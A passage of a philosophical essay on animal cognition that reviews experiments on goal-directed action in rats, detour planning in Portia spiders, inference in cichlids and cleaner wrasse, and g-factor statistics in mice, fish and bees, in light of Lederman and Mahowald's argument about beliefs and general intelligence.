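The second part of the test is called outcome devaluation. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical experiment. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and to pull a chain for a sucrose solution. The experimenter then lets it have as much as it wants of one reward, say the pellets. Finally, the rat goes back to the lever and the chain, but neither delivers anything. A rat that believes the lever brings pellets, and no longer wants pellets, should favour the chain, and rats generally do.

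The experiment includes a second reward to check that the rat isn't merely full or sleepy, which would reduce both acts equally. Withholding the rewards during the test matters even more. If pellets still arrived, the rat might gradually press less because it discovered that pressing now led to something unappetising. Without them, it has to combine two things it learned at different times: that the lever brings pellets, and that pellets no longer appeal.

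Food that repeatedly follows a press may instead create a habit by strengthening a connection between seeing the lever and pressing it, until the sight of the lever alone triggers the press. This connection contains no information about pellets, so it stays just as strong when the rat has eaten its fill of them. Rats do behave this way after long practice. In an experiment that the psychologist C. D. Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less after he made the food sicken them, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing.

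Devaluation has a large effect on less practised rats. In *Repeated Exposure of Adult Rats to Transient Oxidative Stress*, experimenters trained rats on a lever for seven days, then devalued one food reward by letting them eat their fill of it. They compared pressing for the devalued reward with pressing for one that had kept its value. The F statistic was 45.78 in a test straight after training and 49.00 in another test 13 days later. If devaluation made no difference, F would be about 1, and values this high would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The study was about the effects of a chemical, but both treated and untreated rats responded to devaluation.

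For the first part of the test, experimenters weaken the link between act and outcome. We can measure this link as

ΔP = P(food given a press) − P(food given no press)

Suppose a rat receives a pellet in 10% of the seconds in which it presses and in none of the others, so that ΔP is 0.1. The experimenter then also delivers pellets in 10% of the seconds without a press. Pressing produces pellets as often as before, but ΔP is now zero, and rats press less. A mechanism that simply strengthened any act followed by food would not produce this drop. To check whether the free pellets just keep the rat busy eating, experimenters can give it two acts with different rewards and deliver only one of the rewards for free. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* used this method. The rats learned to press a lever and push a tilting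 device. The experimenters both devalued a reward and weakened the link between one act and its reward, so they could assess the two parts of the test separately in the same animals.

Some psychologists have tried to explain the effect of devaluation without appealing to goals. According to *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation*, Donahoe and colleagues proposed that the lever calls up the value of its reward, so a rat that is sick of pellets finds the lever less attractive. An experiment by Dickinson and colleagues in the 1990s is hard to reconcile with this proposal. Their rats pushed a single pole to the left for one food and to the right for another. After one food was devalued, the rats pushed less in the direction that had produced it, even though the pole was the same for both foods. It seems that the rats had learned what each *movement* produced.

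### When an act fails the test

Heyes and Dickinson wanted a test that could show either that an animal has beliefs or that it doesn't. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon that had learned that food followed a small visual signal, and pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. The experimenters then changed the setup so that food followed only if the pigeon did not peck. The pigeon pecked and got no food, so its pecking died away. As the pecking died away, food followed the signal again, and the pecking returned. This cycle happened twice in 40 trials, and such cycles can often continue indefinitely.

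The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had objected that an animal might reasonably keep its belief because it still gets food some of the time. They discussed chicks that kept approaching a food bowl even though this brought food only about 30% of the time. Heyes and Dickinson replied that this doesn't fit the pigeon's cycles of stopping and restarting. The pigeon starts pecking again because not pecking has just brought it food, which makes no sense if it pecks in order to get food. A learned attraction to any signal that food regularly follows explains the whole pattern. A pigeon may still have beliefs that govern its other behavior.

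An animal can also fail because of a flaw in the experiment. Dickinson and Dawson found that rats changed how they worked for a sucrose solution when they became thirsty instead of hungry, but only if they had already tried the solution and the food pellets while thirsty. Rats apparently have to learn from experience that a sweet drink relieves thirst. An experimenter who skipped that step might wrongly conclude that the rats were acting out of habit.

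### Rabbits

There is little direct evidence of this kind for rabbits. Researchers often use them to study learning, but largely because of their eyeblink reflex. In the standard procedure, a tone comes just before a puff of air to the eye, and after enough repetitions the rabbit closes its eye at the tone. Rabbits can learn this even after surgeons have removed their cerebral cortex, so it is weak evidence of belief. Rabbits also learn to step in a wheel when they hear a tone that warns of a shock. This is closer to purposeful action, but the rabbit may step because the tone has become frightening and stepping brings relief, without representing the shock it avoids.

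The case for rabbits therefore rests mainly on evidence from other mammals, but it is a good case. Rabbits are more closely related to rats than to humans, so the last common ancestor of rats and humans was also an ancestor of rabbits. Devaluation experiments have found goal-directed action in both rats and humans. If both inherited it from that ancestor, rabbits have it too, unless their own line has since lost it. It could have evolved separately in rats and humans, but that seems less likely. The rabbit is the safest of the three animal examples in Lederman and Mahowald's argument, even though hardly any of the relevant experiments used rabbits.

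### The detours of Portia

The best evidence about spiders comes from *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that mostly eat other spiders and have brains small enough to fit on the head of a pin. *Portia* often invades its victim's web, and it may take a long detour to reach a good place to attack, losing sight of the prey on the way.

*The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators* (Cross and Jackson, 2016) tested 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders, several of them *Portia*. National Geographic (2016) reported that other species had ignored the walkways that *Portia* used in earlier experiments. This time Cross and Jackson stood the apparatus in a shallow pan of water, which these spiders avoid.

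Each trial began with a spider on top of a tower, from which it could see two boxes. One held lures made from dead prey spiders and the other held similar-sized pieces of leaf. The experimenters chose at random which box held the prey. Both boxes were too far away to reach by jumping, but a winding walkway led to each. When the spider climbed down, the experimenters removed the lures and leaves, so it could no longer use the sight of them to find its way. To reach the correct walkway, it had to walk directly away from where the lures had been, and sometimes it also had to pass the start of the wrong one. Each spider had a single trial and no earlier experience of the apparatus, so it could not learn the route by trial and error.

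*Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) reports that 251 spiders chose the correct walkway and 15 chose the wrong one, a success rate of 94%. Random choices would produce about 133 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 8. The actual figure is more than 14 standard deviations higher, so luck isn't a serious explanation. Cross and colleagues describe all these spiders as *Portia*, but the total may include the other species in the experiment. By comparison, *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* reports that octopuses were right in about three-quarters of trials when they had to choose between two openings after losing sight of their reward.

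The 94% figure includes only spiders that stayed on the tower for at least ten minutes, spent at least four of those minutes looking at the important parts of the apparatus, and then went fairly directly to their chosen route. Cross and Jackson explain these criteria in *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, a 2019 follow-up that also used them. Fewer than 20% of trials in the follow-up failed to meet them.

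In an earlier experiment, reported in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes* (1997), Michael Tarsitano and Jackson tested 624 spiders on 12 arrangements of bent metal rods. In every arrangement, most spiders that climbed a rod chose the correct one, and the effect was statistically significant in five of the six pairs of arrangements. But many climbed neither rod, and the proportion varied between arrangements. Of the spiders that chose correctly, 35% gave up before reaching the end. Spiders on the wrong route gave up more often, nearly half of them at the top of the first pole, although they couldn't see the lure from there on either route. Tarsitano and Jackson could not explain how the spiders knew they were on the wrong route.

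### Do beliefs and desires explain the detours well?

An interpretationist would judge the explanation by its accuracy, power and tractability. The explanation is that the spider wants the prey and believes that one walkway leads to it. This is tractable, because anyone who can see which walkway connects to which box can work out what the spider should do. It is also accurate in the 2016 experiment, where 94% of its predictions were correct, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

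Its power depends on how well it predicts what spiders do in other situations. In the follow-up, Cross and Jackson gave *Portia africana* a single detour to the prey, and in some trials added a causeway that led straight there. A spider that wants the prey should take the causeway if there is one, and the detour if there isn't. A spider that sees only leaves should take neither.

| What the spider saw | Causeway present? | Went to the front edge, facing the box | Went to the start of the detour | Left by an exit |
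|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey | Yes | 49 | 11 | 9 |
| Prey | No | 22 | 38 | 12 |
| Leaves | Yes | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Leaves | No | 4 | 0 | 21 |

The results are in the predicted direction in every case, and none of the 49 spiders that saw leaves took the detour. But the belief-desire explanation is much less accurate here. If we leave out the spiders that walked off the apparatus, it predicts 87 of the 120 choices made after seeing prey, or about 73%. A cruder rule, that the spider heads straight for the prey, predicts 71 of them, or 59%. Only 12 of the 38 spiders that started the detour when they needed it reached the end within 45 minutes without turning back. The belief-desire explanation still does better than the cruder rule, but the 94% alone overstates its accuracy.

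A more sophisticated rule might explain the spider's behavior as well as beliefs and desires do. Perhaps the spider starts by looking at the prey and traces whatever is connected to it, turning back when it meets a gap. Its gaze would end up at the foot of the correct walkway, and it could then go there. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* quotes a description of *Portia* in which the spider picks out an unbroken path in roughly this way and then aims for an early point along it. Tarsitano and Jackson looked for simple rules based on the direction and layout of the routes, and found none. They did not rule out a rule about scanning, and suggested studying scanning next.

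Even if biologists find such a rule, it would not rule out a belief, because people also form beliefs about a route by tracing it on a map with their eyes. The rule would count against a belief only if all it produced was movement toward one pole. If the information can serve different aims, it is much more like a belief, and there is some evidence that it can. Cross and Jackson describe experiments in which another species, *Portia occidentalis*, hunted spiders that spit a sticky gum. It usually made a detour and attacked from behind. But if the prey was carrying eggs in its jaws, and so had to drop them before it could spit, *Portia* usually went straight at it. This looks like a decision that weighs danger against effort, although two fixed responses to two kinds of prey would produce the same behaviour.

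### What the spiders remember

*Portia* has to remember something after it leaves the tower, but perhaps only which pole to head for. The foot of the walkway is still there when the lures have gone, so the spider could go to that pole and then follow the path wherever it goes. Hilton Japyassú and Kevin Laland argue more generally in *Extended spider cognition* (2017) that spiders need less brainpower because they offload some information processing to their webs and surroundings. If so, *Portia* might need few representations to make even an impressive detour.

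Experiments on another genus, *Phidippus*, suggest that jumping spiders can also remember where the prey is. Hill reports in *Orientation by Jumping Spiders of the Genus Phidippus* that these spiders head for a part of the plant that may give them access to the prey. Cross and colleagues explain that the experimenter moved the prey out of view during the detour, and that when the spider reached its intermediate goal, it turned toward the place where the prey should have been. To do this, the spider must allow for its own movement. If the prey was at position **p** relative to the spider at the start, and the spider has moved by **d**, the prey would now be at **p** − **d** if it had not been moved. The prey was no longer there to see, so the spider must have stored the information internally.

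*Portia* also seems to remember what kind of prey it saw. In one experiment that Cross and colleagues review, a spider faced a lure for 30 seconds, and then a shutter hid the lure for 90 seconds. When the shutter rose, the spider faced either the same lure or a different one. Significantly fewer spiders attacked if the species or colour of the prey had changed, but turning the same prey to face another way made no detectable difference.

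*Representation of different exact numbers of prey by a spider-eating predator* (2017) extended the method to numbers. A spider saw a group of lures from one tower, then made a detour to another, from which it saw either the same number or a different number. Spiders were less willing to continue when one lure became two, three or four, when two became three, four or six, or when any of these changes was reversed. Changes between three and four or between three and six had no significant effect, nor did changes in the lures' size or arrangement. Cross and colleagues suggest that *Portia* distinguishes one, two and many, and compare this with the abilities of one-year-old infants.

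These results are good evidence that the spider stores information about its prey and compares it with what it sees later, but weaker evidence that it has beliefs and desires. If a spider wants food and finds two prey where it expected one, we might expect it to continue its attack, yet it became more hesitant. It may be wary of surprises because its prey can kill it, but that explanation comes after the fact. A simple process that halts an attack whenever two images fail to match would explain the results equally well.

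### An escape problem

Cross and colleagues describe an experiment that, unlike these, gave spiders the chance to learn what their own acts would bring about. The experimenters put each spider on an island in a tray of water, with a ring of dry land around the water. The spider could swim to the land, or leap about halfway and swim the rest. The experimenters had chosen at random which method would work for each spider. They made waves with a plastic scoop, which helped the spider across if it used that method and drove it back if it used the other. *Portia* usually repeated a method that had worked and switched after one that had failed.

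In a later version with nine species, the seven that hunt by plucking at other spiders' webs and varying their signals until they get a useful response solved the problem. The other two showed no sign of solving it. Within one species of *Portia*, spiders from Los Baños in the Philippines, where there are many kinds of prey, used trial and error more than spiders from a pine forest at Sagada, both in webs and on the island. Cross and colleagues suggest that an ability that evolved for hunting carries over to an unfamiliar problem.

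The experiment resembles the first part of Heyes and Dickinson's test, because the spider's choice depends on what followed its previous act. But reward and failure can produce this pattern without any belief, by making the spider more or less likely to repeat its last movement. The detour and island experiments didn't address the second part of the test. Cross and Jackson starved all the spiders in their follow-up for a week beforehand, and Tarsitano and Jackson starved theirs for ten days. This made the spiders keen to hunt but left no well-fed spiders for comparison. A closer equivalent of the rat experiment would let a spider eat its fill of one kind of prey, then show it one route to that prey and another route to a different kind.

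### Fish

*Fish can infer social rank by observation alone* (Grosenick, Clement and Fernald, 2007) reports the best-known experiment on inference in fish. Eight male *Astatotilapia burtoni*, an African cichlid whose males fight over territory, watched fights between five other males, A to E. The experimenters arranged the fights so that A beat B, B beat C, C beat D, and D beat E. Each watcher could then approach either of two fighters. These fish tend to stay closer to the weaker of two rivals, and the watchers preferred E to A.

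That result is easy to explain, since A had always won and E had always lost. The choice between B and D is more important, because the watchers had never seen these two fight each other, and each had won against one opponent and lost to another. They still preferred D, as they should if they had worked out from B beating C and C beating D that B would beat D. Since they had only watched, rewards or injuries from the fighters can't explain their choice.

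Simple associative learning might still explain it. Suppose that a watcher keeps a score for each fighter, starting at zero. After each fight the winner's score goes up and the loser's goes down by the same amount:

change = k × [1 − (winner's score − loser's score)]

Here k is a small positive number. An unexpected win changes the scores more than an expected one. If the watcher sees the four fights many times, the scores settle close to 2 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C, −1 for D and −2 for E. The watcher will then treat D as weaker than B without reasoning from one fight to another. The scores would still be internal representations of a kind, because they could be right or wrong about who is stronger and would guide what the fish does. So the experiment is fairly good evidence that cichlids represent the strength of their rivals, but rather poor evidence that they draw logical conclusions.

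The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, known as its clients. Some clients live nearby and have no other cleaner, while visitors can leave if they have to wait, so the wrasse does best to serve visitors first. Salwiczek and colleagues (2012) turned this into a laboratory task with two plates that held the same amount of food. If the fish ate from one plate first, the experimenters took the other away, but if it started with the other, it could eat from both. Wild-caught adult cleaners soon learned to start with the plate that would otherwise disappear, and they learned the reverse when the plates swapped roles. Most of the capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and orangutans in the study were still no better than chance after 100 trials.

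Both plates gave the same immediate reward, so the fish had to favour the choice that brought an extra reward later. But they learned this over many rewarded trials, so the later reward could have reinforced the right first choice without the fish having any belief about the plates. Young cleaners didn't learn the task, and Salwiczek and colleagues concluded that the adults probably succeeded because of their long experience with clients. In *Cognitive evolution in major vertebrate clades*, Bonin, Engle and Bshary credit the cleaner wrasse with many other abilities, including learning general rules and waiting for a better reward, although the species has failed several tests of working memory.

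Archerfish have a precise hunting skill that may involve no choice of goal. They shoot down insects with jets of water. According to *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention*, every fish in a group can start to turn toward the place where the insect will land within a tenth of a second, and they set their speed so as to arrive about 50 milliseconds after it does. This takes accurate information about direction and distance, but a fixed link between how the insect starts to fall and how the fish turns could supply it. We would expect such a link to produce a response this quick.

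None of these fish experiments changed the value of the reward and then tested the fish without further training. Researchers use this test to tell goal-directed actions from habits in rats.

### Morgan's canon

Many scientists would settle the doubtful cases with Morgan's canon, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's rule that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one will do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* lists the canon's status among the field's open issues. The canon applies only when the simpler explanation accounts for the evidence equally well. It therefore does not count against attributing goals to rats, because habit does not predict what they do after devaluation. It is a stronger objection in the cases of *Portia* and the fish, where simpler processes can explain most of the results when each is considered separately.

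But it isn't always clear which explanation is simpler. A sceptic about *Portia* needs a scanning rule for the detours, a matching process for the hidden prey and a third mechanism for the island. Each may be simple, but someone who credits the spider with beliefs and desires can explain all three behaviours with the same few states. In *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* (2017), Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan argue that scientists have no agreed way of ranking mental processes by complexity, and that a general preference for the simpler ones is unjustified. They would also consider evolution. If distantly related animals facing similar problems have evolved the same mental ability, that is some reason to expect it in another animal facing those problems. *Portia* hunts many kinds of dangerous prey, so planning would be useful to it, but I would not put much weight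 on this alone, since plenty of useful abilities never evolve.

### From representation to belief

The experiments on spiders and fish are better evidence of internal representation than of belief. Heyes and Dickinson, who insist on this distinction, ask how anyone could know that a bee's "cognitive map" or a predator's "search image", a stored picture of its prey, has content for the animal itself. They answer that the representation must control behaviour that is rational in light of that content. They add that experimenters have to look for this in situations that differ from the animal's natural ones, because evolution makes even mindless behaviour look rational in the animal's natural environment. The apparatus in the *Portia* experiments was new to the spiders, but the basic arrangement was not, because in nature, too, following an unbroken path towards prey usually leads to it.

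Other representationalists have different requirements. Carruthers requires structured beliefs and desires, and a spider that combines where the prey is with how dangerous it is comes close to having them. Dretske's theory is less favourable to *Portia*, because it makes representation depend on learning. The spiders in the detour experiments had learned nothing about such routes, and Cross and colleagues regard their ability to plan them as innate. The states that guided the spiders would therefore not be beliefs in Dretske's sense, however well they worked. The cichlids come closer to meeting his requirement, because they learned about their rivals by watching them.

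In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley argues that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", with reasons for acting that are tied to a particular context. A spider might have such reasons only when it hunts, which would make it the kind of narrow believer that Lederman and Mahowald's argument needs.

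## Tests of general intelligence in animals

Lederman and Mahowald's argument requires that rabbits, spiders and fish are not highly intelligent. That claim is easy to accept if it means only that these animals are less intelligent than a superintelligence, or than an ordinary person. It is less obvious that their abilities are too narrow to count as general intelligence.

Some researchers have looked for general intelligence in animals by comparing species, for example asking whether chimpanzees solve more kinds of problem than pigeons. Others have compared individuals within a species, for example asking whether mice that learn mazes quickly also learn smells quickly. Cross and colleagues describe a convention of writing *G* for differences between species and *g* for differences between individuals.

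A species can rank very high in G without having any g. If all its members could solve almost any problem equally well, there would be no differences between individuals to measure. A species could also be poor at everything and still have a strong g, as long as the same individuals always did slightly better than the rest. The argument needs a premise about what a species can do, so studies of g are only indirectly relevant.

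### How the g factor works

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The g factor is a statistical summary of this tendency, and researchers often extract it with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between individuals, and calculates the share of the total variance that this sum captures.

Suppose that k tasks all correlate with one another to the same degree, r, which is zero or more. We rescale the scores so that each task has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance k. The tasks are all alike, so they get equal weights, and since the squared weights must add up to 1, each weight is 1/√k. The weighted sum then has a variance of (1/k) × [k + k(k − 1)r], which simplifies to 1 + (k − 1)r. As a share of the total, the first component explains

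(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

| Correlation between tasks | Share explained with three tasks | Share explained with five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 60% |

Even when three tasks are uncorrelated, the first principal component explains 33% of the variance, because it can capture a third of the total by putting all its weight on one task. The figure is usually higher in a real sample, because unrelated tasks correlate slightly by chance and the first component picks up those correlations. A share of 38% can therefore be good evidence of a general factor in a study with five tasks but no evidence of one in a study with three.

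Researchers don't always allow for this. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* cites a rule that a g factor is present if every task contributes positively to the first component and that component explains more than 30% of the variance. Any three tasks will meet the 30% requirement.

### Fifty-six mice

In a well-known 2003 study, the psychologist Louis Matzel and his laboratory tested 56 mice from a genetically varied strain on five learning tasks (Matzel, Wass and Kolata, 2011, *Individual Differences in Animal Intelligence*). In two tasks the mice learned to fear or avoid something, in two they learned to find their way, and in one they learned to tell odours apart. All the mice could eventually learn every task, so the team compared how fast they learned. Mice that were quick at one task tended to be quick at the others, and a single factor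 explained 38% of the variance.

*The causes of variation in learning and behavior*, another account from the same laboratory, calls the method a factor analysis, but Matzel and colleagues specify principal component analysis. The choice of method affects what the 38% implies about the correlations between tasks. Factor analysis in the strict sense counts only the variance that the tasks share. If the correlations all equal r, the factor's share is r, so 38% would imply a correlation of 0.38. Principal component analysis also counts variance peculiar to each task. With five tasks, the first component's share is then (1 + 4r)/5, so 38% implies an average correlation of only about 0.22.

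With a correlation of 0.22, a mouse's speed on one task accounts for about 5% of the variance in its speed on another. The link is weak but probably real. If the five tasks were unrelated, the largest factor would account for 20% of the total variance, or a little under 30% with chance correlations in a sample of 56. The laboratory found similar results with up to nine tasks, and in a sample of 241 mice.

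Matzel and colleagues used 31 measures of the animals' senses, movement, fitness and reactions to stress to check whether the quick learners were just fitter or less easily frightened. Balance, running speed, sensitivity to pain and the usual measures of fear had no consistent relation to learning. Mice that explored more learned faster. But when the experimenters made mice more exploratory, with either an anti-anxiety drug or a series of new environments over 12 days, the mice learned no faster than before.

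These mice therefore seem to have a modest g factor, but that doesn't make them highly intelligent. Not every population of mice has one. The striped mouse study found no significant correlations between tasks, and the first component explained only 20.4% of the variance.

### Cleaner fish

The mouse results don't show why performance on different tasks correlates. Many tasks might depend on one central ability, such as controlling attention. But as Thomson pointed out in 1916, tasks will also correlate if each uses many small processes and any two tasks share some of them. Animals whose nervous systems developed without mishap might also do slightly better on every task. If either of the last two explanations is right, a g factor should appear in almost any animal with a brain.

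In *No evidence for general intelligence in a fish*, Aellen, Burkart and Bshary (2022) looked for general intelligence in the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish that beat most of the chimpanzees tested at a foraging task with two plates. They caught 80 wild females on the Great Barrier Reef. Four died and seven did not take part in every task, which left 69 to analyse.

In the first task, the fish learned that food was behind a yellow triangular plate. The experimenters then moved the food behind a round green one and counted how many trials each fish took to switch. In the second task, a fish had to swim around a transparent barrier to reach food it could see, and the experimenters counted how often it bumped its head. In the third task, a fish could reach food only behind whichever of two plates had more black squares. There were 20 combinations of numbers, so a fish could not do well just by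 memorising which plates were good.

The fish succeeded at all three tasks. They did no better than chance at a fourth, which tested object permanence, the ability to keep track of something that has gone out of sight, and Aellen and colleagues left it out of their analysis. The correlations between the other three were all close to zero:

| Pair of tasks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Switching plates and avoiding the barrier | 0.026 |
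| Switching plates and comparing numbers | −0.137 |
| Avoiding the barrier and comparing numbers | −0.051 |

The first component explained 38.5% of the variance, almost exactly the same as for the mice. Here, that is no sign of a general factor, because three unrelated tasks in a sample of 69 would typically give about 40%. The number task also counted negatively toward the component, whereas a general factor should raise performance on every task.

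Another test makes the results harder to interpret. The experimenters offered the fish a plate of flakes and prawn. The fish prefer prawn, but the experimenters took the plate away as soon as a fish ate any, so a fish had to eat the flakes first to get the most food. Both this and swimming around the barrier should take self-control, yet fish that did well at one tended to do worse at the other, with a correlation of −0.283. Aellen and colleagues could not explain this. Either self-control isn't a single ability in this species, or at least one of the tests measured something else.

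Mammals and birds have brains about ten times larger than those of fish, reptiles and amphibians of the same body size. Aellen and colleagues suggest that a large brain lets an animal use the same abilities across many kinds of task, while a fish relies on more specialised parts. They describe their results as preliminary because they tested only one species and had only three usable tasks.

The title of their paper is easy to misread. In the sense that matters for Lederman and Mahowald's argument, the study may be evidence *for* a little general intelligence in a fish. The fish solved three artificial problems that had little in common, which is some evidence of broad ability. The lack of correlation between tasks means only that the best fish at one task were not the best at the others.

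### The disputed reanalysis

Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023), in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?*, reanalysed the same data and reported a weak general factor. It explained 29.9% of the variance in the original three tasks, and 19.3% in a second analysis that added the feeding test. Summaries that give 19% refer to the second analysis.

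Woodley of Menie and colleagues averaged each fish's ranks across the tasks, then correlated each task with this average. All the correlations were positive, which they took to suggest a general factor. But each task is part of the average, so it would correlate with the average even if it were unrelated to the other tasks. With k unrelated tasks, each of these correlations is 1/√k, and the factor appears to explain 1/k of the variance. That is 33% for three tasks and 25% for four, so both published figures are lower than unrelated tasks would produce.

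The three-task result also follows directly from the near-zero correlations in the original study. For switching plates, the correlation with the average is

(1 + 0.026 − 0.137) / √[3 + 2 × (0.026 − 0.137 − 0.051)] ≈ 0.54

and this is the value that Woodley of Menie and colleagues report. The reanalysis therefore adds no evidence of a general factor.

They treat the factor as a hypothesis for larger studies to test. They also rightly point out that measurement error weakens correlations. If each of two tests correlates only 0.5 with a repeat of itself, a true correlation of 0.4 between the abilities they measure will show up as 0.2. The number task is a particular concern because the fish differed little in their scores on it. So the cleaner wrasse could have a g factor that these tests were too crude to detect.

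Woodley of Menie and colleagues also found that the four-task factor was not significantly smaller than the average for 12 other species, which was about 30%. But four unrelated tasks would give 25%, which is even closer to that average than the fish's factor is, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the fish have a general factor.

The figures for individual species also show that the size of the factor is a poor guide to a species' intelligence. They are 57% for Trinidadian guppies and 65% for Australian magpies, but only 19% for chimpanzees and 17% for dogs. The studies used different tasks and methods, which could account for much of the variation. The guppy result, from 80 fish on three tasks, is also a reason not to treat the cleaner wrasse as typical of fish.

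Honeybees may even have a general factor. *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2024) reports one that explained 46.8% of the variance in about 29 bees that learned about colours, and 52.3% in about 21 bees that learned about smells. The study's method counts only shared variance, so 33% is not the baseline for these figures.

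The bees in each group learned which of two stimuli came with sugar, then the reverse, and then that each of two stimuli came with sugar when presented alone but not when presented together. The factor correlated 0.94 with the first task in the colour group and 0.997 in the smell group. The factor may therefore be little more than how fast a bee learns a simple association, which would also help with the other two tasks. The samples are very small, and Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues stress the need for independent replication.

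### Working memory in the cleaner wrasse

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind for a short time and use it in pursuit of a goal. It predicts performance on a wide range of tasks in both mice and people, so an animal without it might be expected to lack a g factor too. Bonin, Manrique and Bshary (2025), in *Cleaner wrasse failed in early testing stages*, tested for it in four experiments:

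| What the fish had to do | Number of fish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eat four pieces of food from a plate without going back to an empty spot | 9 | 0.38 mistakes per trial when the food was hard to see, against 0.23 when it was visible |
| Visit four compartments without re-entering one it had emptied | 5 | No better than chance |
| Eat from one plate, then choose correctly between that plate and another | 15 | 47% correct if the right choice was the same plate, 54% if it was the other |
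| Make a similar choice with both plates in view from the start | 23 | 52% correct, not significantly different from chance |

In the last three experiments, the fish usually had to remember for five to ten seconds what they had done. Bonin and colleagues found no clear evidence of working memory in any of the four experiments, and doubt that the species has it. They suggest that working memory and the g factor may both require the larger and differently organised brains of mammals and birds.

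The tests may have been at fault. The fish could have passed either plate experiment without working memory, by learning to approach or avoid whichever plate seemed more familiar, but they didn't learn to do this. They may never have understood the task. In an earlier experiment by Salwiczek and Bshary, cleaner wrasse used what they had learned about a plate 2.5 to 15 minutes earlier. It would be strange if a fish could remember a plate for several minutes but not for ten seconds. Bonin and colleagues suggest that the fish's clients in the wild usually return after minutes rather than seconds, so the longer delay may suit it better.

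The fish may also have had too little reason to try, because the plate experiments offered only two choices. Bonin and colleagues describe experiments in which New World monkeys settled for being right half the time in two-choice tasks, and paid more attention only when a random choice would succeed 11% to 13% of the time.

Bonin and colleagues' standards would also exclude the evidence from *Portia*. The researchers require an animal to combine or update what it remembers, and they expect a distraction to disrupt its performance. *Portia* may have hesitated to attack prey that had changed behind a shutter only because the prey seemed unfamiliar, and the experimenters did not test the effect of a distraction.

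Even a fish with no working memory could have beliefs. It could have a lasting memory of where food is and swim there when hungry. Cleaner wrasse meet clients 800 to 3,000 times a day, and Bonin and colleagues suggest that so much practice may make up for a lack of more complex abilities. If they are right, the species could be very good at dealing with clients and unremarkable at most other things. Lederman and Mahowald's argument depends on this kind of narrow ability.

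### Macphail's hypothesis

Comparisons between species are more relevant to the argument, but they are hard to make fairly. The psychologist Euan Macphail proposed, as a hypothesis to be refuted, that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence in kind or degree. He argued that when one species does better than another, the cause may be its eyesight, its motivation or some other feature of the situation. The cleaner wrasse's success against chimpanzees is easy to explain this way because the task imitated a choice that the fish faces every day.

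Cross and colleagues think many objections to the hypothesis are sound. In one set of experiments, monkeys and pigeons learned to sort the same visual stimuli into categories. Some categories depended on a single feature and others on a combination of two. The monkeys, but not the pigeons, learned the single-feature categories faster, presumably because the monkeys could attend to one feature and ignore the other. The main difference in procedure was that monkeys touched a box on a screen while pigeons pecked a key, which seems unlikely to explain the result. Rats fell somewhere between the two species on a similar task.

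Cross and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of nine kinds of task in which great apes did better overall than other primates. An advantage across many tasks is harder to attribute to the details of any one task. Primates with larger brains also tend to perform better.

If Macphail were right, a fish would be as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and it would be hard to argue that fish have only narrow abilities. But his hypothesis excludes humans, so it gives no reason to think that any of these animals is near the human level.

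### The case for calling Portia intelligent

Macphail said little about spiders, which Cross and colleagues think was a serious omission. They understand intelligence as flexibility in solving problems, and they treat it as a matter of degree. They borrow an informal classification from Daniel Dennett. "Darwinian" creatures rely on solutions that evolution has built in. "Skinnerian" creatures learn by trial and error, and "Popperian" ones work out what to do before they act. "Gregorian" creatures, above all humans, also think with the help of tools such as language.

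Cross and colleagues argue that *Portia* is Popperian because it can choose the right detour on its first attempt. Its trial-and-error hunting is also flexible, since it can pluck a web with any combination of its eight legs and two palps (small appendages near the mouth).

The strength of this case depends partly on the definition of intelligence. Some definitions require an animal to acquire new knowledge and use it, and *Portia*'s unlearned detours would count for little under them. Cross and colleagues reply that an innate ability can still be flexible. Legg and Hutter's measure supports their view, since it counts success regardless of where the ability came from. But a high score also requires success in many different environments, and nearly all of *Portia*'s impressive behaviour involves catching prey. The main exception is the escape from the island, a problem with only two options.

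The spider's brain is also tiny. Biologists estimate that even much larger spiders have only tens of thousands of neurons, compared with about 85 billion in a human. A single human neuron may have as many connections as a spider has neurons. Neuron count is an imperfect measure of intelligence, since elephants have about 100 billion, but having roughly a million times fewer neurons than a human probably limits how many kinds of problem a spider can solve.

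### If fish and spiders are cleverer than they seem

Even if fish and spiders can solve a wider range of problems than Lederman and Mahowald assumed, this would barely weaken their conclusion, which concerns human and superhuman intelligence. A fish that can learn to choose the larger number of squares, or a spider that can tell one from two, still performs far below an ordinary human adult on most cognitive tasks.

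It is harder to show that attitudes don't imply *general* intelligence. This would require a species that clearly has attitudes and clearly has only narrow abilities, and the experiments haven't found one. Rats provide the best evidence of goal-directed action, but Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which a general factor explains 54.5% of the variance in rats and 32.2% in mice. The cleaner wrasse is a better candidate for narrow abilities, although it solved three quite different problems. The experiments on it did not test what it does when a reward loses its value, so they have not established that it acts on beliefs and desires.

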